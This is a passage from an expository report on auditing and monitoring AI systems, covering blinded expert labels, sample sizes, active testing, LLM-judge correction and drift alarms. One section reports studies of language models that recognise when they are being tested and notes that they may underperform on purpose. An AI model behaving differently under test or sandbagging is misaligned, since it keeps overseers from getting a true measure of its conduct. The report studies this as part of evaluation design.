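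The audit's weak point is its ground truth, which relied on one unblinded auditor per scan. Auditors could have overlooked bleeds that the AI also missed. Ten such bleeds would lower the AI's true score to 96 out of 122, or 79%. Several co-authors also work for Qure.ai, which developed the program, so an independent repetition with blinded labels would be worthwhile.

### Blinding when the output is text

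A radiologist can decide whether a scan shows bleeding without knowing what the AI decided. Blinding is harder with a clinical note or a customer conversation, because no single text is correct and the expert has to read the AI's text to judge it. The organisation can still keep the expert from seeing any score given by an AI judge, the other experts' ratings and the version of the system that produced the text. Before experts read a note, it could also have them list the facts the note must contain, which would make omissions easier to spot.

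Luo and Gao of Meta describe a partly blinded way to evaluate AI agents that answer customers for businesses. An AI judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation independently, so the reviewer can't anchor on the judge. Their label stands if they agree; otherwise, another reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. Highly rated annotators check a sample of these decisions, and experts can overrule them. This process lets the strongest reviewers concentrate on disputed cases.

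The arrangement can miss a failure when the judge and the first reviewer both overlook it and so agree. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing a random sample of agreements. The second reviewer also reads the judge's argument and may be influenced by it.

In 75.6% of one agent's cases, the judge alone was right about whether the customer's task had been completed. Human reviewers alone were right in 67.9%, and the combined procedure in 82.1%. For another agent, the judge and the reviewers were each right in 75.0% of cases alone and 81.7% together. Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals, and the study was observational, so these figures are encouraging but not conclusive. Their first independent audit found that a judge in use for over a year detected failures caused by the agent itself no better than chance. The measures for the judge's individual components had looked acceptable,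 and the human reviewers had been making up for this weakness.

Late in the study, the reviewers' labels began to match the auditors' labels on every measure. Luo and Gao conclude that the reviewers' accuracy could no longer be measured, not that it had become perfect. Their conclusion is sensible because two sets of labels that never differ are probably not independent.

### Keeping the test secret from those who take it

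Hiding the AI's answer from the expert keeps it from influencing the expert's label. A separate kind of blinding hides which cases belong to the test from the system and its operators. Without it, they may handle test cases more carefully than usual, and the test will measure their best performance instead of their normal performance.

Tests of medical laboratories allow a direct comparison of declared and blinded evaluation. *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) tested up to 42 laboratories using blood samples with known lead levels. The laboratories received some samples as a declared test and others disguised as ordinary patient specimens. Their results fell outside the acceptable range for 4.5% of the declared samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones. In the first phase, seven of 22 laboratories passed the declared test but scored below the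 80% pass mark on disguised samples. Parsons and colleagues considered most of the differences too small to matter clinically, but an inspector who had only the declared results would have missed all seven laboratories.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston laboratory disguises tests as real cases. For a drink-driving case, staff in a separate quality division invent a suspect, an address and an offence. They put blood with a known alcohol content into a standard police kit and send it through the police property room like any other evidence. Between 2015 and 2018 they submitted 973 samples of various kinds, and analysts recognised 51 (about 5%) as tests. Unlike most declared tests, these cases also check how the laboratory receives and assigns its work.

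An easier way to test an AI system already in use is to draw the sample after the work is done. Medica's tool picked scans that qER had already analysed and radiologists had already reported, so neither could have treated them specially. This works only for situations that have already occurred. Developers who want to know how a model would behave in a new or dangerous situation have to construct one, and the model may detect that it is a test.

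### Language models that recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions such as whether the interaction was likely part of a benchmark. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

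Li and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.89 does not by itself show that models improved.

Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may never check for one unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The transcripts may also have contained misleading clues. Differences in which model wrote the real-use transcripts explained about 11% of the variation in scores in one experiment, and every model tested rated Claude's transcripts as more like real use than GPT's or Gemini's.

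Models sometimes write in their reasoning, without being prompted, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal states of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows only that the information is present. In several studies also cited by Li and colleagues, researchers altered internal signals related to test awareness and the models' safety-related behaviour changed, which is stronger evidence that the information matters.

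It would be difficult to correct a test score for this, since a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, behave worse because nothing real is at stake, or underperform on purpose. More realistic test environments help only partly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that the task itself can reveal that the model is being tested. If nobody yet uses a model for a certain high-stakes job, the model has good reason to suspect that a request to do it is a test.

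Li and colleagues want developers to report how recognisable a test is alongside its results. This seems right for constructed tests. For routine errors, a random sample of completed work is better, because the model produced its answers before anyone selected the cases.

### Errors that a well-run test still misses

A test measures a system's performance only in the period its cases come from. Suppose the constructed system passes a quarterly test and an update the next day doubles its error rate. It will make about 1,300 additional errors in the 13 weeks before the next sample, and the test can't prevent any of them.

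Random samples usually miss rare errors too. If the system makes a particular dangerous mistake once in a week's 10,000 cases, a random sample of 200 has a 2% chance of including it. A good average result is therefore poor evidence that the system doesn't make rare, dangerous mistakes.

A larger or more frequent sample would reduce both problems, but it would not catch errors that the criteria don't cover. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes up doctors' consultations and leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the criteria cover accuracy and tone but not follow-up instructions, the note can pass. They warn that criteria may narrow during drafting towards whatever people can label consistently, and they recommend recording the criteria that the drafters considered and dropped.

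Grading replies one at a time can create the same blind spot. An agent may ask a customer for an order number the customer has already given, or contradict an earlier promise. Each reply looks reasonable on its own, so the experts will not see the problem. Luo and Gao grade whole conversations for this reason.

### Cases on which experts disagree

Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit by Misrai and colleagues (2026) in which an AI flagged possible problems in transcripts of 124 urology consultations. Three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which flags were meaningful. The AI's accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's judgment was used as ground truth.

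How to handle disagreement between experts depends on the question. A note either contains the emergency instruction or it doesn't, so if two experts disagree, one of them has made a mistake and a third can settle the matter. Whether the note is complete enough is a matter of judgment, and two competent doctors may give different answers. A majority vote would then produce a single label but hide the disagreement.

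Disagreement between experts can have a large effect on a test result. Suppose that two experts label 200 yes-or-no cases, agreeing on 180 and disagreeing on 20. The AI is wrong on four of the 180, and on each of the other 20 its answer matches one of the experts' labels. Its error rate could be from 2% (4 of 200) to 12% (24 of 200), depending on how the disagreements are resolved. If the pass mark is 5%, evaluators can't tell from this test whether the system passes. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reporting agreed and disputed cases separately, and checking whether other defensible labels would change the conclusion.

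Even when all the experts agree, they may be wrong about a disease that the scan does not show.

### Why a sealed test set wears out

Labels are expensive, so an organisation will want to reuse them. It can keep a sealed set, a collection of labelled cases that the system's developers never see. The first result is a fair estimate of the system's performance on similar cases. Later results become less reliable once developers use earlier ones to decide what to change.

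Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a system on the same 200 sealed cases and sees only the scores. If each version has a true error rate of 1%, each has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of making no errors on the set. If the versions err independently, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 94%. The team can then pick that version and report an error rate of zero, although the version is no better than the other 19. Versions of the same system tend to share errors, which weakens this effect but does not remove it.

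If the developers also learn which cases failed, they can fix those cases without fixing the underlying weakness. Replacing old cases with new ones helps, but Abou Mrad and colleagues note that this is not enough. Developers who receive a score after every change can still learn what the criteria reward and what assessors tend to overlook. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want release decisions to rest on cases that played no part in choosing the new version, or on a protocol that limits how much developers learn from repeated tests.

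Developers can still run each new version on a worn-out test set to check that old failures have not returned. Luo and Gao keep a fixed set of expert-labelled conversations for testing new versions of their judge. But estimating the current error rate requires experts to label a fresh random sample of recent work.

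## What blinded tests cost in expert labels, and how to need fewer

In a blinded test, experts are paid to repeat work that the AI, and often a colleague, has already done, and they find this tedious. A radiologist labelling a scan has to read it from scratch, without the AI's marks or the earlier report, usually after the patient has gone home. If the AI is wrong on 1% of cases, 99 of every 100 labels confirm that it was right.

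### How long a label takes

Labelling a case can take seconds or many minutes, depending on the task. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) timed 54 online workers as they sorted messages from a phone company's customers into 21 categories. The workers weren't experts. Those without AI help took 9.4 seconds per message and chose the right category only 72% of the time. Pay averaged about 5 cents a message across the study. The freelancers who checked a chatbot's answers for Recchia and colleagues spent about 20 minutes researching each question. A thousand cases would take less than three hours at 9.4 seconds each and about 333 hours at 20 minutes each.

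Medical labels can require a doctor to review a patient's chart and make a clinical judgment. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) call physicians' attention the central constraint on checking such labels, because it is easy to buy more computing time but not more physician time. The calculations below assume five minutes per label. An organisation can time its own experts on 20 or 30 cases and scale the totals to match.

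The effect of fatigue on label quality is less certain. Sessions in the message-sorting study lasted at most 30 minutes, which is too short to reveal much about fatigue. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in long sessions, but approving commands is a different task from labelling cases.

If tired experts overlook findings, the test could miss some of the AI's errors and count some of its correct answers as errors. An organisation can check for this by placing cases with well-established answers at random points in each session, then comparing the experts' accuracy on these cases early and late in the session.

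### How many labels a test needs

Suppose experts label 300 random cases and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The organisation can therefore put the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 1%. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three:

- upper bound after n cases without an error ≈ 3 ÷ n

The labelling would take 25 hours. But even a good system, with an error rate of 0.2%, has only a 55% chance of making no errors in 300 cases, and a single error raises the upper bound to about 1.6%.

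Detecting a change takes more labels. Suppose the system's usual error rate is 1% and the organisation wants to know if it has risen to 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (a two-sided test) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise to 2%, which statisticians call 80% power. With p₀ for the usual rate and p₁ for the raised one, the normal approximation gives:

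- n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here that is [(1.96 × 0.0995 + 0.84 × 0.14) ÷ 0.01]², or about 980 labels. One expert would need 82 hours, and two experts who each label every case would need 163 hours between them. Detecting a doubling of a rarer error takes far longer:

| Usual error rate | Raised error rate | Labels | Hours for one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
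| 5% | 10% | 185 | 15 |
| 1% | 2% | 980 | 82 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9,900 | 825 |

These figures apply when the usual error rate is known. If the organisation has to estimate both the usual rate and the current one, say by comparing last quarter's sample with this quarter's, it needs about 2,320 labels in each quarter to tell a 2% error rate from a 1% rate.

Testing subgroups separately multiplies the work again. To run the 980-label test at each of five hospitals, experts would have to label 4,900 cases, which takes 408 hours. Even if nothing had changed, there would be a 23% chance that at least one of the five tests raised a false alarm, and using a stricter threshold to reduce that chance would require still more labels.

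A large sample can also include too few cases from a small subgroup. If 5% of patients are children, a random sample of 980 includes about 49 of them. Finding no errors among those 49 leaves an upper bound of 6% on the error rate for children, so a system that does well overall could be much worse for them without the test detecting it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 cases and found that confidence intervals from bootstrapping, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the data, were almost always too narrow. For a single yes-or-no rate, it recommends the Wilson score interval instead.

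### Sampling difficult cases more often

Stratified sampling can reduce these numbers. The organisation divides its cases into groups that probably have different error rates, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. It then weights each group's result by the group's share of all cases:

- estimated error rate = sum over the groups of (share of all cases × error rate in the group's sample)

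Neyman allocation, the most efficient way to divide labels among groups, gives each group a number of labels proportional to its share of cases times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's error rate. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) adapts this rule to language models.

In the constructed example, a tenth of the cases are difficult, and the system is wrong on 5.5% of those and 0.5% of routine cases. Neyman allocation assigns about 26% of the labels to the difficult cases. About 740 labels then estimate the error rate as precisely as 980 from a simple random sample, which is a quarter fewer. Without the weights, the estimate would be 1.8% on average instead of 1%, because the sample contains too many difficult cases.

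This saving is calculated rather than measured, and it depends on a reasonable guess at each group's error rate. If the organisation used 80% of its labels on the difficult cases, it would need about twice as many labels as with simple random sampling. If the groups have similar error rates, stratifying saves almost no labels. It still helps with small subgroups, since experts can label 980 children's scans directly, while a random sample would need 19,600 patients to include that many children.

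The formula can also give too small a sample. Imagine software that flags 90% of the wrong outputs and 3% of the correct ones. Under Neyman allocation, with flagged and unflagged cases as the two strata, about 220 labels could replace 980. Only about 145 of the 220 would fall on unflagged cases, and experts would most likely find no errors there. Even then, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2% on the error rate among unflagged cases, which make up nearly the whole workload. An organisation worried about missed errors has to label many more unflagged cases. It should also hide from the experts which group each case came from.

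### Letting a model choose the cases

Active testing applies the same idea to individual cases. A second model, the surrogate, takes little compute to run and predicts how wrong the AI system is likely to be on each unlabelled case. Software then draws cases at random, giving a higher chance to those with larger predicted errors. An expert labels each case drawn, and the software may update the predictions before the next draw.

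The resulting sample deliberately contains too many likely errors, so each case needs a weight. Suppose there are N cases in the pool and the budget allows M labels. If the software chose the m-th case with probability q from those remaining, a standard method called LURE gives it this weight:

- weight = 1 + (N − M) ÷ (N − m) × [1 ÷ ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

The estimated error rate is the average of weight × error, where the error is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one. If every remaining case has the same chance of selection, all the weights are 1 and the method is the same as ordinary random sampling. In a large pool, a case with five times the average chance gets a weight of roughly one fifth. Every case needs some chance of selection, because no weight can correct for a kind of case that the software never picks.

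A poor surrogate can make active testing worse than random sampling. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, compared several methods with budgets of up to 500 labels, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. On both of their image-classification datasets, random sampling estimated the system's average loss more accurately than LURE. They think the surrogate probably tracked the real losses poorly. If the surrogate gives a low chance of selection to a case on which the system does badly, that case receives a very large weight if it is selected, and the estimate jumps.

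*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports accurate estimates for language models and a running indication of how well the method is working. That indication would help an organisation that can't know in advance whether its surrogate is good enough. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues object that the paper's confidence intervals have no theoretical guarantee, because they treat the weighted results as independent even though each selection depends on earlier ones.

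Choosing between two versions of a system can take far fewer labels than estimating either version's error rate, because experts need to label only the cases on which the versions disagree. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used this approach to choose among several ways of adapting an image classifier. On one benchmark, their method reached 79.3% accuracy with about 612 labels, while a rival selection rule needed 7,065 to reach 79.2%. The saving is less impressive because one fixed adaptation scored 79.7% with no labels. They also show that if the cases chosen for labelling favour the worse version strongly enough, extra labels only make the wrong choice more certain.

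### Taking labels from existing reports

Hospitals already have millions of expert opinions in their files. A language model can turn a finding in a radiologist's report, such as "no bleeding", into a label without taking up any more of the radiologist's time. The label is blinded only if the report predates the AI or was written by someone who didn't see its output.

The extraction can also go wrong. Ye and colleagues checked MedCalc-Bench, a public test in which language models calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. To produce the labels, GPT-4 had extracted the relevant facts from each note and scripts had calculated the scores. Of the 1,047 test labels, at least 27% were probably wrong or were for questions with no valid answer. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, the script counted part of a coma score twice.

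GPT-4 is an old model, and calculating a score is harder than finding a diagnosis in a report, so 27% is probably too pessimistic for a simple extraction today. But the extraction must be very accurate, because its errors count against the AI just as an expert's mistakes do.

Leading language models scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower when Ye and colleagues graded them against the original labels instead of the corrected ones. Most of the corrected labels came from a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so part of the gap could reflect mistakes that the models share.

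To limit the physicians' work, Ye and colleagues had five copies of Gemini recalculate each score without seeing the original label. Three physicians then divided up 50 of the cases where the old and new labels differed most, and worked out most of the answers without seeing either label. They agreed with the new label in 37 cases and with the old one in 10.

This repairs labels efficiently, since the physicians reviewed fewer than 5% of the test cases. It can't establish how accurate the labels are overall, because the physicians saw only the most disputed cases, not a random sample. Five copies of the same model can also agree on a misreading, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge.

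### Correcting an AI judge with a few human labels

An AI judge can grade every output, but its average is biased if it is too strict or too lenient. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures this bias on a small random sample and subtracts it. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) contrasts this with most earlier work, which tried to build better judges. The basic formula is:

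- corrected error rate = judge's rate on all cases + (experts' rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose a judge grades 10,000 chatbot replies and calls 30% of them wrong. Experts label a random 200 without seeing the judge's verdicts, with these invented results:

| | Judge says wrong | Judge says right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say wrong | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Experts say right | 20 | 140 | 160 |
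| Total | 56 | 144 | 200 |

The experts found 20% of the sample wrong and the judge 28%, so the judge's rate is 8 points too high. The corrected error rate is 30% minus 8 points, or 22%.

A refinement called power tuning adjusts how much the judge's verdicts count. It starts from the experts' rate (20%) and adds only part of the difference between the judge's rate on all cases (30%) and on the sample (28%). The best fraction here is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 21.2% with a margin of error of about 4 points. With the experts' labels alone, the margin would be about 5.5 points.

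The gain depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' labels. Arawjo gives this formula for the number of ordinary expert labels that would be equally informative, where n is the number of expert labels and N the number of cases the judge grades:

- effective labels = n ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − n ÷ N))

In the example, ρ² is 0.48, so the 200 labels are worth about 375. In Arawjo's simulations, each human label was worth about 1.5 ordinary ones when ρ² was 0.4 and about 2.3 when it was 0.6, but there was almost no gain at 0.2.

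When errors are rare, even a judge that seems excellent may save few expert labels. Suppose a judge catches 90% of wrong outputs and flags 3% of correct ones. If 20% of outputs are wrong, its ρ² is 0.75, and each expert label provides as much information as almost four would without the judge. If 1% are wrong, most of its flags are false alarms and its ρ² falls to 0.20. It would have to cut its false-alarm rate to about 1% to get ρ² above 0.4. Prediction-powered inference is therefore more promising for a chatbot with frequent minor faults than for a scanner program that is right 99% of the time.

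The correction also requires experts to label a random sample of cases. If developers adjust the judge after seeing those labels, it will agree with experts more on these cases than on others, and the correction will be too small. Most versions also assume a fixed sampling plan, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), so an organisation needs a specialised method to choose each new case based on earlier results.

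Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system under comparison and sets 15 as an absolute minimum. For rare errors, even 30 is far too few. At an error rate of 1%, a random sample of 30 has a 74% chance of containing no errors, and evaluators would then learn nothing from the experts' labels about the errors the judge misses.

The correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with experts. Arawjo simulated comparisons between systems of equal quality, in which a sound test should find a difference only 5% of the time. When the judge was biased but its agreement with humans was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), uncorrected yes-or-no verdicts produced a false difference about 37% of the time. The few remaining disagreements can all favour the same system, for instance because the judge prefers longer answers.

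Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer an older correction, which is the formula for recovering an error rate from overrides, with the LLM judge in place of the human reviewers.

In the chatbot example, the judge caught 36 of 40 wrong replies (90%) and flagged 20 of 160 correct ones (12.5%). The formula gives (30% − 12.5%) ÷ (90% − 12.5%), or 22.6%, close to the other estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) also starts from a judge's measured catch and false-alarm rates and uses them to test whether a system meets a standard.

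This approach works even when the labelled cases contain a different share of errors from the cases under test. An organisation could reuse labels from a month with more errors, provided the judge's catch and false-alarm rates had stayed the same. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the two sets differ, but they acknowledge that their own estimate can be less precise. In one of their examples, the judge wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. Even with unlimited judged cases, it takes about 200 human labels to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points. An interval of that width is adequate for a chatbot that fails a fifth of the time, but too wide to distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate.

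Organisations can also combine prediction-powered inference with active testing, as Ashouritaklimi and colleagues did, using a second model to predict the right answers. Their method estimated losses more accurately than random sampling or LURE in nearly every comparison, including on the image datasets where LURE alone had done worse than random sampling. But the comparisons used continuous measures of loss, so they are weak evidence about how many labels the method saves when measuring rare yes-or-no errors.

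### Showing experts the AI's answer

The most obvious shortcut is to let the expert see the AI's answer and correct it where necessary. In the message-sorting study, AI suggestions reduced the average time per label from 9.36 seconds to 8.81 (6%) with a weaker model and to 9.07 (3%) with a stronger one. Suggestions helped when the right category was among the five shown, but workers who had to open the full list took longer than those without suggestions.

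Accuracy rose too, from 72% to 79% with the weaker model and 78% with the stronger one, although only the improvement with the weaker model was statistically significant. That is a reasonable trade for someone who wants good labels to train a new model, but a bad one for testing the AI that made the suggestions, because workers accepted 11% of the weaker model's wrong suggestions and 26% of the stronger model's. Some workers would have chosen the same wrong category without help, so these figures overstate the AI's influence. Still, Desmond and colleagues suspect that the stronger model's better record made workers trust its mistakes more.

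If experts accept 26% of the AI's wrong answers and the true error rate has risen to 2%, the test would measure about 1.5%. To distinguish this from a fixed limit of 1%, the organisation would need about 3,800 labels instead of 980. A 6% saving on each label would not come close to offsetting the increase. Software can still save experts time without hinting at the answer, for example by opening a patient's earlier scans or filling in the administrative parts of the form.

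## Continuous monitoring: signals, alarms and missing ground truth

Monitoring software can check every output without an expert reading it. In the constructed example, that means all 10,000 cases a week, including those the system handles the day after a blinded test. Its main weakness is that most of the signals it tracks do not include the correct answer.

| Signal | What the software compares | Does it contain the right answer? |
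|---|---|---|
| Input drift | Recent inputs with earlier ones | No |
| Output drift | Recent outputs with earlier ones | No |
| Disagreement between models | The AI's output with other models' outputs | No, only other models' answers |
| Recorded outcomes | The AI's output with what happened later | Often, but late |
| User complaints | The number and kind of reports with the usual pattern | Sometimes |
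| Rule checks | An output or action with a fixed requirement | Yes, for whatever the rule covers |
| AI judges | An output or action log with written criteria | No, only a model's opinion |

### Changes in inputs, outputs and agreement

Software detects input drift by comparing recent cases with those from a reference period. It might track the brightness of scans, the age of patients or a numerical summary of each image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated a stream of 100 images a day for 60 days. Its method detected a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays, which would be useful to a hospital whose AI had been tested only on adults. But input signals can't show how well the AI handled the new cases. They also miss concept drift, in which the right answer changes but the scans don't, as can happen when treatment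 guidelines are updated.

Output signals, such as the share of positive results or the average length of a reply, reflect the AI's behaviour more directly. They would quickly expose an update that made the AI call every scan normal. A moderate rise in positive results is harder to interpret, because it could mean more sick patients or more wrong flags. Errors can also cancel out in the count of positive results. If an update to the constructed system caused 50 extra missed findings and 50 extra wrong flags a week, that count would stay the same while errors doubled from 100 to 200.

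Another option is to run several models on the same case and see whether they agree. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for an AI that detects bleeding on head scans. Five other models read each scan, and the share that agree with the main AI serves as a confidence score. The method works without access to the main AI's inner workings, which hospitals rarely have for a commercial product, but it needs labelled scans to train the five models.

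In a test on nearly 3,000 scans, alerts about doubtful positive results improved accuracy whether bleeding was common or rare. When bleeding was rare, alerts about doubtful negative results often did more harm than good. With so few bleeds to miss, most of these alerts can be false. For example, suppose the AI clears 9,500 scans, 20 of which show a bleed. If the monitor flags 70% of those 20 and 5% of the rest, radiologists receive 14 useful alerts and 474 false ones.

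The monitor's own mistakes were mostly on very subtle bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding. Radiologists also find these cases difficult, so agreement between models gives the least protection where human review is also weak.

### Outcomes, complaints and rules

Recorded outcomes come closest to ground truth. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a surgical risk calculator built from the records of 1.4 million patients, including whether each had died or suffered a complication. A hospital can eventually check every such prediction, though it may have to wait weeks or months. Many other outputs have no outcome to check against. For example, no later event establishes whether a doctor's note was complete.

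Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, want patients, staff and developers to be able to report suspected AI errors, just as they can already report a drug's side effects. Automatic logs record each step the software took but may lack the clinical context that engineers need to reproduce an error. A good report would therefore include the system's version, the other equipment involved, the working conditions and the sequence of events.

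Even a detailed complaint is only a suspicion. Doctors can sometimes test whether a drug caused a symptom by stopping the drug and seeing if the symptom goes away. Engineers can similarly test a suspected cause by rerunning the case and changing one component at a time. The number of complaints, like the number of reviewers' reports, is a poor guide to the error rate.

A rule check tests an output or action against a fixed requirement, such as that a dose adds up correctly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from consultations. *One note in three* reports several errors that simple rules might have caught. One note gave a patient's temperature as 13.7°C, and two of the scribes recorded physical examination findings after telephone consultations. Rules could flag both mistakes if someone had thought to write them. But no rule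 about plausible temperatures would catch a note that recorded 37.3°C when the patient had said 38.3°C.

### Turning a signal into an alarm

The simplest alarm tests each week's value separately. At the 5% level, it goes off when the value is so extreme that it would occur only 5% of the time if nothing had changed. On average, one signal then gives a false alarm every 20 weeks, and twenty signals give one every week. If the twenty signals are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is 64%. If every alarm led to the 980-label test described earlier, experts would spend an average of about 82 hours a week investigating changes that had not happened.

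A stricter limit reduces false alarms, but a small, lasting change may then go undetected for months because no single week is extreme enough. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by adding up small excesses from week to week:

- S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the signal's value in week t and S(t) is the running total, which starts at zero. Each week the chart subtracts an allowance, k, so that ordinary fluctuations don't build up. Usually k is half the shift the organisation wants to detect. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of low values can't offset a later rise. The chart raises an alarm when S(t) exceeds a limit, h.

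Suppose the constructed system normally gives 1,000 positive results a week, with a standard deviation of 30, and the hospital wants to detect a lasting rise of 30. It defines x(t) as the number of standard deviations above normal, so k is 0.5. In this invented series, the rise begins in week 4:

| Week | Positive results | x(t) | x(t) − k | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,009 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
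| 2 | 982 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1,042 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1,027 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1,051 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 1,024 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 1,045 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 1,048 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 5.2 |

With the limit h set at 4, the alarm goes off in week 8. It would have gone off in week 7 with a limit of 3, and in week 9 with a limit of 5. No week reached two standard deviations above normal, so an alarm that tested each week separately against that threshold would never have gone off.

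A higher limit means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. If weekly values are independent and follow a normal distribution, the averages are:

| Limit h | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting a lasting rise of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 weeks | 6.4 weeks |
| 4 | 336 weeks | 8.4 weeks |
| 5 | 930 weeks | 10.4 weeks |

An alarm that tested each week separately, with a limit set to give one false alarm every 336 weeks, would take about 25 weeks to detect the same rise, three times as long as the CUSUM. With twenty independent charts, a limit of 4 gives a false alarm about every 17 weeks and a limit of 5 about every 47 weeks. A higher limit also delays detection. If the change also added 100 wrong outputs a week, raising the limit from 3 to 5 would allow about 400 more of them before the alarm.

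In practice, a flu season raises the number of positive results for several weeks in a row, and the chart will signal a lasting change. Hospitals can reduce this problem by comparing each result with what they would expect for that patient or season. Even then, an alarm about positive results shows only that their number has changed. Someone has to label cases to find out whether the AI has become less accurate.

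### Whether drift predicts lost accuracy

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural test of drift detection. They studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after the disease emerged. A detector that combined data from the images and the AI's outputs picked up the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The AI's average AUROC, which here measures how well it ranks X-rays with a disease above those without it, barely changed.

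A hospital that treated the drift alarm as proof of lost accuracy would have been wrong by this measure. But an average can also hide harm. When Kore and colleagues simulated changes in the mix of hospital sites, average performance measures moved by less than 3%, while results for individual diseases were more likely to show a change. They also warn that an AI with no category for a new disease may call it normal.

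Detection depended heavily on the number of images. When the researchers increased the proportion of male patients, samples of 500 X-rays never produced a significant result. With 4,000 X-rays, the detector registered a 40% increase. A hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect that many. Sensitivity also varied between age groups, for reasons the researchers could not explain. The detector picked up a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients aged 65 or over had to reach 30% before it was detected.

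In other cases, drift and lost accuracy coincide. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* tested an AI that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. Each time the researchers introduced images from a different manufacturer's equipment, another age group or another department, their monitor detected drift and the AI's AUROC fell.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tried to separate harmful drift from harmless drift. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the contrast, and gave them to two publicly available AI models. Monitoring the models' internal representation of the images, a list of numbers computed just before the final answer, raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations, compared with 52% when monitoring the outputs.

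The researchers then changed the internal representation only in directions that have no effect on the final layer's output, so the outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. These changes could not have affected any answer, but the representation monitor raised an alarm in all six tests, while the output monitor raised none.

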